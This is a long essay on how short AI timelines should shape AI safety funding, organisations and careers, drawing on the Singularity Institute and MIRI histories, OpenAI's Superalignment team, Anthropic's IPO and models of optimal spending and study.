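A funder large enough to shape the whole field also has to consider how much work the field can absorb. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. In the model, unspent money grows by 20 per cent a year at first and by 8.5 per cent later. Doubling yearly research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress, which is a reason not to spend everything at once. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, more achieves a lot, and then the gains level off.

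The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 6% |

If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder should save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, there is no time to save, so the best rate is the highest in the table. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent a year. They also found that a warning shortly before AGI would improve the chances considerably, since the funder could then spend much of what it had left. Even so, the possibility of such a warning made it best to spend more beforehand.

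Cook estimated the model's roughly forty inputs and admitted to having thought about some of them for no more than five minutes. An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never gave a best spending rate above 5 per cent a year, even with AGI expected soon. Its author also doubted the model. The two models' results differ so much that the choice of model affects a funder's budget about as much as the choice of timeline.

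Saved money can also be lost while there is still time to spend it, a risk the 2022 model hardly covers. Cook and Corlouer put the wealth available to effective altruism, the movement behind most AI safety funding, at about $32 billion. More than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which he lost the following month when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

A donor who expected AGI in 2030 had eight years left in 2022, as does a donor today who expects it in 2034. Anyone who still expects it in 2030 has only four years left, and should probably spend even faster than the first column suggests.

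### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The philosopher William MacAskill drew nearly the opposite conclusion from short timelines. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a 2026 reply, he argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money away during the intelligence explosion. He estimated that such a donor might give 5 per cent of their budget before the end of 2029, while the reply suggests 30 to 50 per cent. MacAskill thinks AI investments may do very well, and that money will achieve more once AIs can fully replace human workers. He would still fund the best opportunities available today, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and anything that helps donors give faster later.

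The best argument in the reply is that other donors will get richer too. Suppose a donor could provide half of all the funding by giving a billion dollars this year. If they wait until their investments have grown tenfold, they will have ten billion. But future donors already hold AI shares, which will also have grown tenfold, so the ten billion might be one per cent of the trillion dollars a year then available. New organisations also need years to find out what works, and donors need practice at giving away large sums.

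The two sides also disagree about what the money is for. Mowshowitz thinks that by the time of the explosion, people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding. That is a strong objection if the aim is to prevent a takeover. But one commenter explained that MacAskill expects the futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them may matter more than survival. A donor who agrees has some reason to save money for later, though only if people still control AI by then.

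### What early money should buy

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord put rough numbers on the reasons for and against waiting. He thought specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later, because nearsightedness might lead researchers to address the wrong risk or a problem that ordinary AI researchers would have solved anyway. But an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended building up the field over the following decade and leaving most specialist research until after that, apart from some early work to win academic respect or find out whether a risk was real.

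This advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year needs about 25 years to turn one hour of work into a hundred. In twelve years it turns one hour into about nine, and in four years only two. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now that researchers can examine AI models that may resemble the dangerous ones. On 2026 timelines, donors should therefore fund more direct research, as Ord expected they eventually would.

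Growth can still produce results quickly if it means training people rather than building a movement. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over 80 per cent of the alumni of MATS, a training programme, now work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many people that capable might have found such jobs without it.

Donors also have to decide which possible dates to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt observed that many people will be able to work on the dangers of an AI that arrives late, but only those working now can do anything about one that arrives early. He compared AI arriving between 2015 and 2035 with AI arriving between 2035 and 2085. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of a little extra work is then proportional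 to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work that people will do before AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. In a second model, where work attracts more work and both fields keep growing exponentially, he found that work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

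Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. If AI is now as likely to come before then as in the following fifty years, and his other figures still hold, work on early AI is fifteen times as valuable as work on later AI in his first model and three times as valuable in his second. The two models then lead to the same conclusion, which they did not in 2015. But the other figures have surely changed, and they were shaky to begin with. In the first model, using all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and using all the highest gives about 150.

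A donor who accepts this should still fund some other work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives an example of work that suits later dates: building up AI safety research in China, which would probably take a long time. If AI comes late, that work will be valuable only if somebody started it early.

### From "time is short" to "fund this organisation"

Even if time is short, a particular organisation may not deserve money. A donor also needs to know that the organisation can make progress, that it would do more with extra money, and that nobody else would use the money better.

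The Singularity Institute grew quickly after its 2004 matching appeal, when it was trying to raise one subsistence salary. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, three donors gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2009 the institute reported the theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget of about $541,000. Its reserves would not have covered a year's costs, so saving was prudent, but it spent less than it received in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008.

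Several people asked GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, whether the institute was a good place to give. In the GiveWell blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepted that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at those risks, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky's notes from an interview with the institute in early 2011 show that its case for funding then depended little on AI timelines. It was spending about $500,000 a year, including about $80,000 for Yudkowsky's salary, and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. Karnofsky asked whether it could do much more with much more money. Its representatives said they had no immediate plans for more funding because they were still laying the groundwork, though a project to build a Friendly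 AI might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. If that was true, a donor could have kept the money until the team existed, however short the timeline.

Karnofsky also saw few achievements that would impress an outsider. He suggested that people with rare insights into AI should be able to sell something harmless, such as better translation software. The institute answered that knowledge useful for building AI in general might help someone build an unfriendly one first. This is a reasonable worry, but it left donors with little to judge the institute by.

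In May 2011 Karnofsky called Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors. Tallinn put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 10 per cent or more, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. According to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky objected that the institute's research seemed a bit like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that doing nothing was much worse, even if it was not the ideal time to start. But he too thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing.

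Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call. When Tallinn compared their work to defusing a bomb, Amodei doubted that they understood the situation well enough to say that. He thought the bomb might look quite different from what they expected, or that their efforts to defuse it might set it off.

### Withholding the money

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky concluded that withholding funds was probably better for the institute's mission than donating. In his view, it should still have some money, but less than it had. He thought that even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked its theory of Friendliness, launching an AI built on that theory would be more than 90 per cent likely to end in disaster, because nobody could have tested it first.

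Karnofsky preferred "tool" AI to "agent" AI. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would also drive the car. He thought tools were safer and could help people study how to make agents safe, but the institute had hardly discussed tool AI. He expected the institute's theory to end up irrelevant, or harmful if it had any effect. He was also unimpressed by the theft, the lack of notable endorsements, and supporters' belief that they were more rational than other people.

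He had nothing against the cause, and suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund until better organisations appeared. He argued that this would also give the institute a reason to improve.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then the institute's executive director, accepted much of the criticism of how it had been run. But he thought reforming the institute would be easier than building a new one, since it had already gathered donors, talent and experience. It had spent most of its time attracting supporters because it lacked the people and the few million dollars a year needed to start a proper research team. He also thought tool AI was less safe than it sounded, because even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

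In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser listed recent improvements, such as a database of donors, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened without more money than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying much of it had cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He also admitted that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, but said he was happy to ask by 2012.

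His account supports Karnofsky about the past, since lack of money had not been the main obstacle. It gives less support to the claim that withholding money would help, because the reforms began before Karnofsky's essay and while the institute's income was healthy. In the technical dispute, Karnofsky correctly expected that AI companies would not build their models from a theory of Friendliness, and Muehlhauser correctly warned that they would go on to build agents.

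### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Some supporters told Karnofsky that he didn't have to believe in the institute's staff or arguments, because with the future of humanity at stake, even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He called this a form of "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However unlikely the stranger's story is, a big enough promise can always make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive. The same argument would support any charity that promised enough, so it gives no reason to choose one charity over another.

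In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, Nick Beckstead defended acting on small probabilities. He noted that a single vote in some American states has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting is not irrational. By the same reasoning, it could be worth paying for a one-in-ten-million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point. That is an expected reduction of one in a billion, which he thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve.

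With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction saves eight lives on average. If another charity can save a life for $5,000, it can save eight for $40,000, which is much less than many people could give in a lifetime. Beckstead's figure therefore shows that giving to AI safety need not be foolish, but AI safety is the better choice only for donors who count future generations or who can reduce the risk by much more than one in a billion.

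Karnofsky answered that he distrusted a probability with no evidence behind it when his mind could not assign a number low enough to cancel out the stakes. He did not object to low probabilities as such, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. The institute agreed with him on this. Its representatives told him in 2011 that they did not use the argument, and Muehlhauser wrote that the chance of a large impact was not tiny.

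The chance that AI goes badly is very different from the chance that one more gift prevents it. Tallinn could put the danger above 10 per cent and still have no idea what another $10,000 would do at the institute. Vast stakes also magnify a small chance of doing harm as much as a small chance of doing good. If a gift has a two-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a three-in-a-billion chance of causing one, larger stakes increase its expected harm. Karnofsky believed the institute's work was more likely to do harm than good, so for him the high stakes counted against giving.

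### The money in 2026

Karnofsky's project for evaluating more speculative causes later became Open Philanthropy, which made its first large AI safety grants in 2015. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is now one of the largest funders in the field. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

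Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026.

Coefficient Giving calls its expansion urgent and has launched a project to encourage more ambitious new organisations. But it says that when moving money conflicts with having an impact, it puts impact first. This caution makes sense even on short timelines, since even a quick grant achieves nothing if the recipient has no useful work to do. Cook and Corlouer noted in 2022 that funders lacked both good projects that could grow and staff to assess projects, and that early grants could help with both problems.

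The growth in funding also gives a rough idea of how much impact a donor lost by waiting. If a donor had followed Karnofsky's advice in 2012 and invested $1,000 at 8.5 per cent a year, about the long-run return on American shares, it would now be worth about $3,100. In 2012 the $1,000 would have been about 1/500 of what the institute spent in a year. Today the $3,100 is about 1/320,000 of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety. If the value of a gift depends on its share of the total, as Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* rule implies, the early gift was worth more unless the institute's work was some 600 times less useful than the work the money would fund today. Karnofsky thought the institute's work probably had no use at all, so he could accept this arithmetic and still advise waiting, but a donor who thought it even slightly useful should have given at once.

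### Donors who hold Anthropic shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026, making some of the people most worried about AI very rich. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will become millionaires, although many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring.

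This money changes what counts as spending quickly. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion a year is a quarter of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer thought was available for AI safety in 2022, well within the range they recommended. But it is less than 1 per cent of the founders' pledge. Much of the pledge will go to other causes, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. If 15 per cent went to AI safety, the proportion Cook and Corlouer assumed for effective altruist money, that would be about $17 billion. Giving it away at Dickens's rate of 20 per cent a year would mean $3.4 billion in the first year, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

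Most employees who want to give at once have to wait. If the window has a 20 per cent chance of closing each year, there is about a 9 per cent chance that it closes during a five-month wait. Donors who already have cash can help by paying for organisations to hire staff and test their plans now, so that they are ready to use the larger gifts when they arrive. These donors' money will probably also be a larger share of the total this winter than at any later time.

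Once Anthropic's shareholders can sell, they have a reason to keep some of their shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise just when safety work needs money most. Keeping them would be a useful hedge for one donor among many with other kinds of wealth, but it works less well when a large part of the field's future funding is in the same company. If the shares rise sharply, everyone will have money at once, and there may be too few researchers to spend it on. If they crash, AI may still be dangerous, and safety organisations could lose many of their funders at the same time, as they did when FTX failed.

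The shares can also put donors' wealth in conflict with their aims. A long, binding pause might make people safer, but it would probably lower Anthropic's value and so reduce the money available for safety research. A donor who sells a fixed part of their holding each year would have less to lose financially from a pause, and could keep funding research during it even if the share price fell.

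## How urgency shapes organisations and careers

Unlike donors, who can let their money grow while they wait, researchers can't save their working years for later. People who think time is short therefore have to decide how long to study, whom to work for and how much to explain to outsiders. In 2004 the main question was whether Yudkowsky should stay at an independent institute or join a university, and new researchers face much the same choice.

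### What a doctorate costs and buys

A doctorate offers a salary, expert criticism, credibility with non-experts, and eventually students who can join the work. In 2004 Medina gave most weight to the salary and to having a research record. But if a doctorate takes *D* years out of a window of *W* years, and a fraction *f* of that time still goes into useful alignment research, the degree increases the researcher's total output over the window only if it makes them more than (*W* − *fD*) / (*W* − *D*) times as productive afterwards as they would have been without it.

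| Doctorate | 5-year window | 10-year window | 30-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, none of it useful research | never pays | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Six years, half of it useful | never pays | 1.75 times | 1.13 times |
| Three years, none of it useful | 2.5 times | 1.43 times | 1.11 times |
| Three years, half of it useful | 1.75 times | 1.21 times | 1.06 times |

If thirty years remain to solve alignment, almost any benefit justifies a six-year degree, but if only ten remain, the degree has to make a researcher far more productive. It might do so by allowing the researcher to become a professor and supervise students. A professor with four students, each half as productive as the professor, gets three times as much done as the professor would alone. But a new graduate usually needs several more years to become a professor, and by then the ten years are nearly over.

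The table assumes that the window closes on a fixed date, which makes study look worse than it is. If the window has the same chance of closing every year and a median of five years, it has a 44 per cent chance of outlasting a six-year degree. Over a forty-year career, the degree is worthwhile if it makes the researcher at least about 2.3 times as productive. With a median of ten years, the threshold is about 1.6, compared with 2.5 if the window closes after exactly ten years.

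Whether a doctorate delays research also depends on what the person would otherwise do. Someone who would otherwise need an ordinary job and could do research only half the time loses no research time by taking a funded doctorate that leaves half the time free. Yudkowsky was close to that position in late 2002, when his fellowship was running out.

### Independence and its critics

Around 2010, when the institute was ten years old, a critic on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started the year before, asked why the institute needed to exist. Einstein did physics while working as a patent clerk, and the critic imagined him instead setting up a "Relativity Foundation" and spending ten years advertising a theory without publishing any rigorous results. Yudkowsky answered that he could not do justice to two jobs, and was insulted by the idea that he could do his work in his spare time.

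A defender of the institute gave a better answer, which was that academic careers did not reward this kind of work. The economist Robin Hanson had spent many years on fairly standard topics to get tenure, and economists did not count his papers on machine intelligence towards his career. Bostrom's work on superintelligence was not a good way to advance in philosophy either. He could concentrate on it because he had founded his own centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, which depended mostly on donations. So a researcher could have a university's name and colleagues while working on a topic that did not help an academic career, but only with money from donors, which the institute being defended needed anyway.

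In late 2011 another critic wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. The defenders could name a few who did, including the philosopher David Chalmers. He thought the institute's work on decision theory was a major advance but was frustrated that nobody had explained it properly to academic philosophers. The defenders conceded that the institute had no staff with doctorates and published little.

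One participant worried that even brilliant researchers could wrongly believe they had proved an AI Friendly. After decades of practice, cryptographers still often prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof is wrong or that their definition of "secure" left something out, and proving that an AI is Friendly seemed harder. A small group that expects to rely on one proof, with no time for a second attempt, especially needs outsiders to look for its mistakes.

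Muehlhauser, who had just started running the institute, replied that explaining its strategy in public was often a poor use of time. He expected to learn more from an hour each with Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing up his thinking for casual readers. He may have been right about any particular four hours, but his critic pointed out that the institute's public discussions of decision theory had made real progress and had attracted people who later became its research associates. The institute could not have found those people through private conversations with well-known experts.

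The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is trying to combine independence with academic standing. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They want to define safety precisely and design systems that meet the definition, as cryptographers learned to do after years of patching broken codes. They plan to share ideas early and bring in visitors from universities and AI companies.

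RESI says "It has to be" when asked whether this is fast enough, which is a reason to hurry but not evidence that it will succeed. It has better reasons for thinking it could succeed in time: foundational fields have sometimes moved quickly, AI can now help check proofs, and partial results may improve current systems. Because its founders include a Turing Award winner, it also started with the credibility that Yudkowsky was unwilling to spend six years acquiring.

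### Writing to find recruits

Yudkowsky gave up years of research to write hundreds of essays on rationality. He explained in 2011 that he had spent several years failing to interest others in the work, and had concluded that they needed to learn the basics first. He believed that people who did not understand expected value, or how badly intuition handles large numbers, would always prefer a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases. He said that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began writing the essays.

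He still planned to finish a book on rationality, spend at least a year studying mathematics, and only then return full-time to the theory of AIs that rewrite themselves. This was a long detour for someone who had refused a doctorate because of the time it would take. The reasoning is sound if the writing draws in enough researchers. If four years of writing produce two full-time researchers for the following ten years, the result is twenty years of research, five times as long as the writing took.

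In late 2011 a critic noted that the essays had apparently not yet produced any full-time Friendly AI researchers for the institute. A defender replied that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were interested, and that some had started doctorates in AI, but there was no research team for them to join. Yudkowsky, who was supposed to lead one, was busy writing. He had thought a doctorate was too slow a route, but the institute had attracted possible recruits before it was ready to employ them.

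### Why MIRI kept changing its plan

MIRI has changed its main activity several times, but its own statements show that only some of these changes came from beliefs about how much time was left.

The first plan had a deadline of 2010, which Yudkowsky chose so that it would be finished before nanotechnology arrived. But he turned to alignment around 2003 because he no longer expected superintelligence to be kind by default, a reason that would have applied whether AI was ten years away or a hundred.

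Predicted dates for AI did not explain MIRI's move to mathematics either. MIRI (2013) cut its public outreach because it doubted that more was worth much, and because Oxford and Cambridge had begun similar work with a prestige it could not match. Its comparative advantage was in Friendly AI theory, and mathematicians could take an interest in a clearly stated problem without accepting its views about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Research workshops cost only about $5,000 each, so MIRI could use them to test how to make progress before hiring anyone. A year later, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) went further, leaving most outreach to university centres and others.

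Timelines became an explicit reason for MIRI's strategy in 2017. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff had come to think AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. But if it arrived sooner, fewer important new organisations would appear before then, so good relations with DeepMind and OpenAI mattered more. AGI would also be more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

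That second inference has held up well, but MIRI's largest bet went against it. From 2017 its leaders were most excited about finding new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment companies use to train nearly all modern models. They thought models trained this way would be too hard to understand and align. Even if they were right, their alternative had to catch up with a fast-growing industry in less time than they had previously expected.

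MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. The first reason its *2018 Update* gives is that "we're in a hurry to decrease existential risk". MIRI expected researchers to save the time they spent explaining half-formed ideas, and to think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea might help someone build a dangerous AI.

Short timelines weaken that last reason for keeping research private, as MIRI acknowledged. If existing methods were about to reach AGI, an abstract new theory would have no time to influence how companies built it, so publishing would do little harm. Publishing would be more dangerous if AGI was far off. MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, and its leaders did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Their decision to keep results private therefore rested partly on the possibility of short timelines and partly on the possibility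 of long ones.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the programme had "largely failed", partly because "we were moving too slowly" given the problem's difficulty and the time he thought was left. He was not sure whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and told supporters it would make its case when its plans were more solid.

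The latest change came in 2023, when MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers could move quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll that autumn, which most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. But shorter timelines alone would not have justified the change, since they could also have been a reason to work harder on alignment. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, which made an international halt seem less hopeless. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons.

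One of Bourgon's colleagues, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She expected little regulation within one to three years and thought MIRI's longer-run advantage was still research, especially research that governments could use to write safety standards. Another critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work. The prediction about influence now looks too pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in September 2025, and a congressman held it up in Congress the following January, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). But no government has halted AI, so the strategy has not achieved its goal.

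### The safety case for building it first

Much larger organisations have instead concluded from short timelines that they should develop advanced AI themselves. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email made public through Musk's later lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's founding announcement that December made the case in more general terms, arguing that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that the world would then need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

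This argument assumes only that somebody will build AI eventually, that a careful builder will do it better, and that an organisation cannot take the lead at the last moment, so it does not depend on AI being close. OpenAI's 2018 charter adds that the company must be at the cutting edge to have any influence. To avoid a race, the charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. In late 2026, many forecasters think AGI may be about that close, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

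Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that AI might reach human level within about a decade and that some dangers appear only in the largest models. On this view, safety researchers need such models, which are too expensive for universities or charities to build. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's decision may have delayed the field by some months, but OpenAI's release supports the claim that if one developer waits, another will soon go ahead.

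The objection is that each such company hastens the danger it was founded to address. Altman had wanted OpenAI partly so that Google would not be first, but OpenAI gave Google a reason to hurry. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. Former OpenAI founders and staff have also started at least three competitors, including Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Each new company gives the next founder better grounds for arguing that others will soon build advanced AI anyway.

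How much this matters depends on what the company does with its position. If its entry shortens a ten-year window to eight, alignment research has to go 25 per cent faster over those eight years to make up the loss. Access to powerful models might speed up research that much, particularly experimental work, but it would do little for the kind of research Soares considers most important, which needs years of sequential thought. The company may also improve the outcome by influencing competitors and governments, a benefit that this calculation omits. But founders usually have a stake in believing that their influence will be large, so outsiders should ask for evidence of it.

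### Four years, ten months

OpenAI made the clearest attempt to give alignment a deadline of its own. In July 2023 Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They thought superintelligence could arrive that decade. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

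The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it with large amounts of computing power. This would require AI that could help people judge answers they could not check themselves, and ways to look for bad behaviour and bad reasoning inside a model. The team would also need to test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods detected them.

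Its best-known experiment, published that December, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The researchers used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to label examples for GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. With an added technique that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers when they differed from the weaker model's labels, it performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was far better than the weaker model, so weak supervision had drawn out much of GPT-4's ability, though not all of it.

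Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never provided the promised 20 per cent.

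Even if a company kept such a promise, the project could have had only a small share of the company's computing power by the end. The 20 per cent referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1 per cent of it by July 2026. A fixed amount suits a project that needs to start quickly, but not one that expects to need most of its computing power in its last year, when it has an automated researcher to run.

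The four years would have ended in July 2027, within the period when the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. The deadline was therefore reasonable, but the company did not stay committed to it, because the belief that AI was advancing quickly also made every chip valuable to the teams building products. Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue similar work. A researcher at such a company may have access to better models than any university could offer, but less control over whether the work continues.

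### Careers, study and savings

In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, citing the chance that AGI would come by 2030. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that companies cannot keep expanding their chips and research staff at the recent rate much beyond that date, so AI would either become transformative by about 2030 or start to advance more slowly. If he is right, people able to do useful work now should start quickly, but those who need longer to train still have a good chance of contributing in time, because the period of slower progress could last for decades.

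Short training programmes suit the first group. MATS takes about three months, which is 5 per cent of a five-year window, so a researcher needs to become only about 5 per cent more productive to make it worthwhile. It provides supervision and criticism, but not the depth that years of doctoral study can. A student who has nearly finished a degree should usually finish it, since most of the work is done. Someone about to begin a six-year course should ask how much alignment research they could do during it.

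Some people should prepare for AGI to arrive late. Byrnes (2026) writes in *My AGI safety research* that the main threat he is working to address has not changed since 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is different from language models and more powerful. If language models become AGI first, his work may come too late or be about the wrong kind of machine. But if they don't, few other people will be ready for the kind he studies.

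Whether such a plan is worth choosing depends partly on who else can join later. Suppose language models have an 80 per cent chance of becoming the first AGI and a hundred people work on aligning them, while two people work on the alternatives, which have the other 20 per cent. Cotton-Barratt's rule is that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, so one more person would do about twelve times as much good in the smaller group. But if fifty more people would switch to that group once language models stalled, one more person now would do only about half as much good there as in the larger group. A plan that produces results late is therefore strongest when the work takes years to learn and others could not catch up quickly.

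A few people have changed their private lives too. Soares, now MIRI's president, has put nothing into his retirement account for a decade, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). He thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. That is a good reason to save less, but not to save nothing. In a simple model, each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. Someone who would normally divide their money equally between now and retirement should then still keep 29 per cent for retirement if they have a 40 per cent chance of living to see it.

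In his 2001 message about 2008, Yudkowsky gave both good and bad advice of this kind. A correspondent born in the early 1950s had joked that the Singularity would now come before he had paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky told him not to count on that, because the range went up to 2020, but added that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that he could rely on the Singularity having happened by then. If the correspondent had relied on this, he would have still owed money on his house in his seventies.

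### Too fast and too slow

MIRI is the best-documented case of urgency weakening outside review. It kept most of its work from 2017 to 2020 private, so nobody outside could have told it early on that the approach was failing, and outsiders still can't say why it failed. Privacy may still have been right if the ideas were dangerous. But the time saved by not explaining the work was less useful than it seemed, since the researchers spent it on a programme they later gave up.

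The dispute continued after MIRI turned to the public, when a commenter on Bourgon's update asked why it published its main views on LessWrong instead of in reviewed journals. Someone replied that a friendly journalist can get an article out in weeks, while academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long. Another commenter answered that MIRI had held these views for decades. That answer is strong when applied to MIRI's basic argument, which it could have submitted to journals at any time since 2004, but weaker when applied to its comments on a model released last month.

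The movement has lost credibility, sometimes unfairly, when dates it named have passed. A target or a vivid scenario gets more attention than a probability distribution, but people tend to remember only the year. Yudkowsky once said he had a "target date" for the Singularity, not a forecast, and that it was 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He never got the money, but the writer Kevin Kelly later listed 2005 among failed predictions. Many readers similarly mistook 2027 for the median forecast of *AI 2027*.

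There is less evidence about exhaustion. Yudkowsky said in a podcast in early 2023 that he had burned out and was taking time to rest after more than twenty years of trying to prevent a catastrophe, but one person's account cannot show that urgency was the cause. Whether overwork helps also depends on how much time is left to solve alignment. A researcher who works 20% above a sustainable pace for three years, then loses a year to burnout, does 3.6 years' work in four. They come out ahead only if time runs out before the end of the fourth year, which nobody can know when they start.

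Being slow does harm too, and MIRI is also the documented case of this. By Soares's account, three years on one programme was too long for the time available. Hurrying had not prevented this, but testing ideas more quickly eventually helped. When researchers moved out of the city together during the pandemic, MIRI found that they got feedback sooner, ran more decisive experiments and changed direction more often, most significantly by abandoning the programme.
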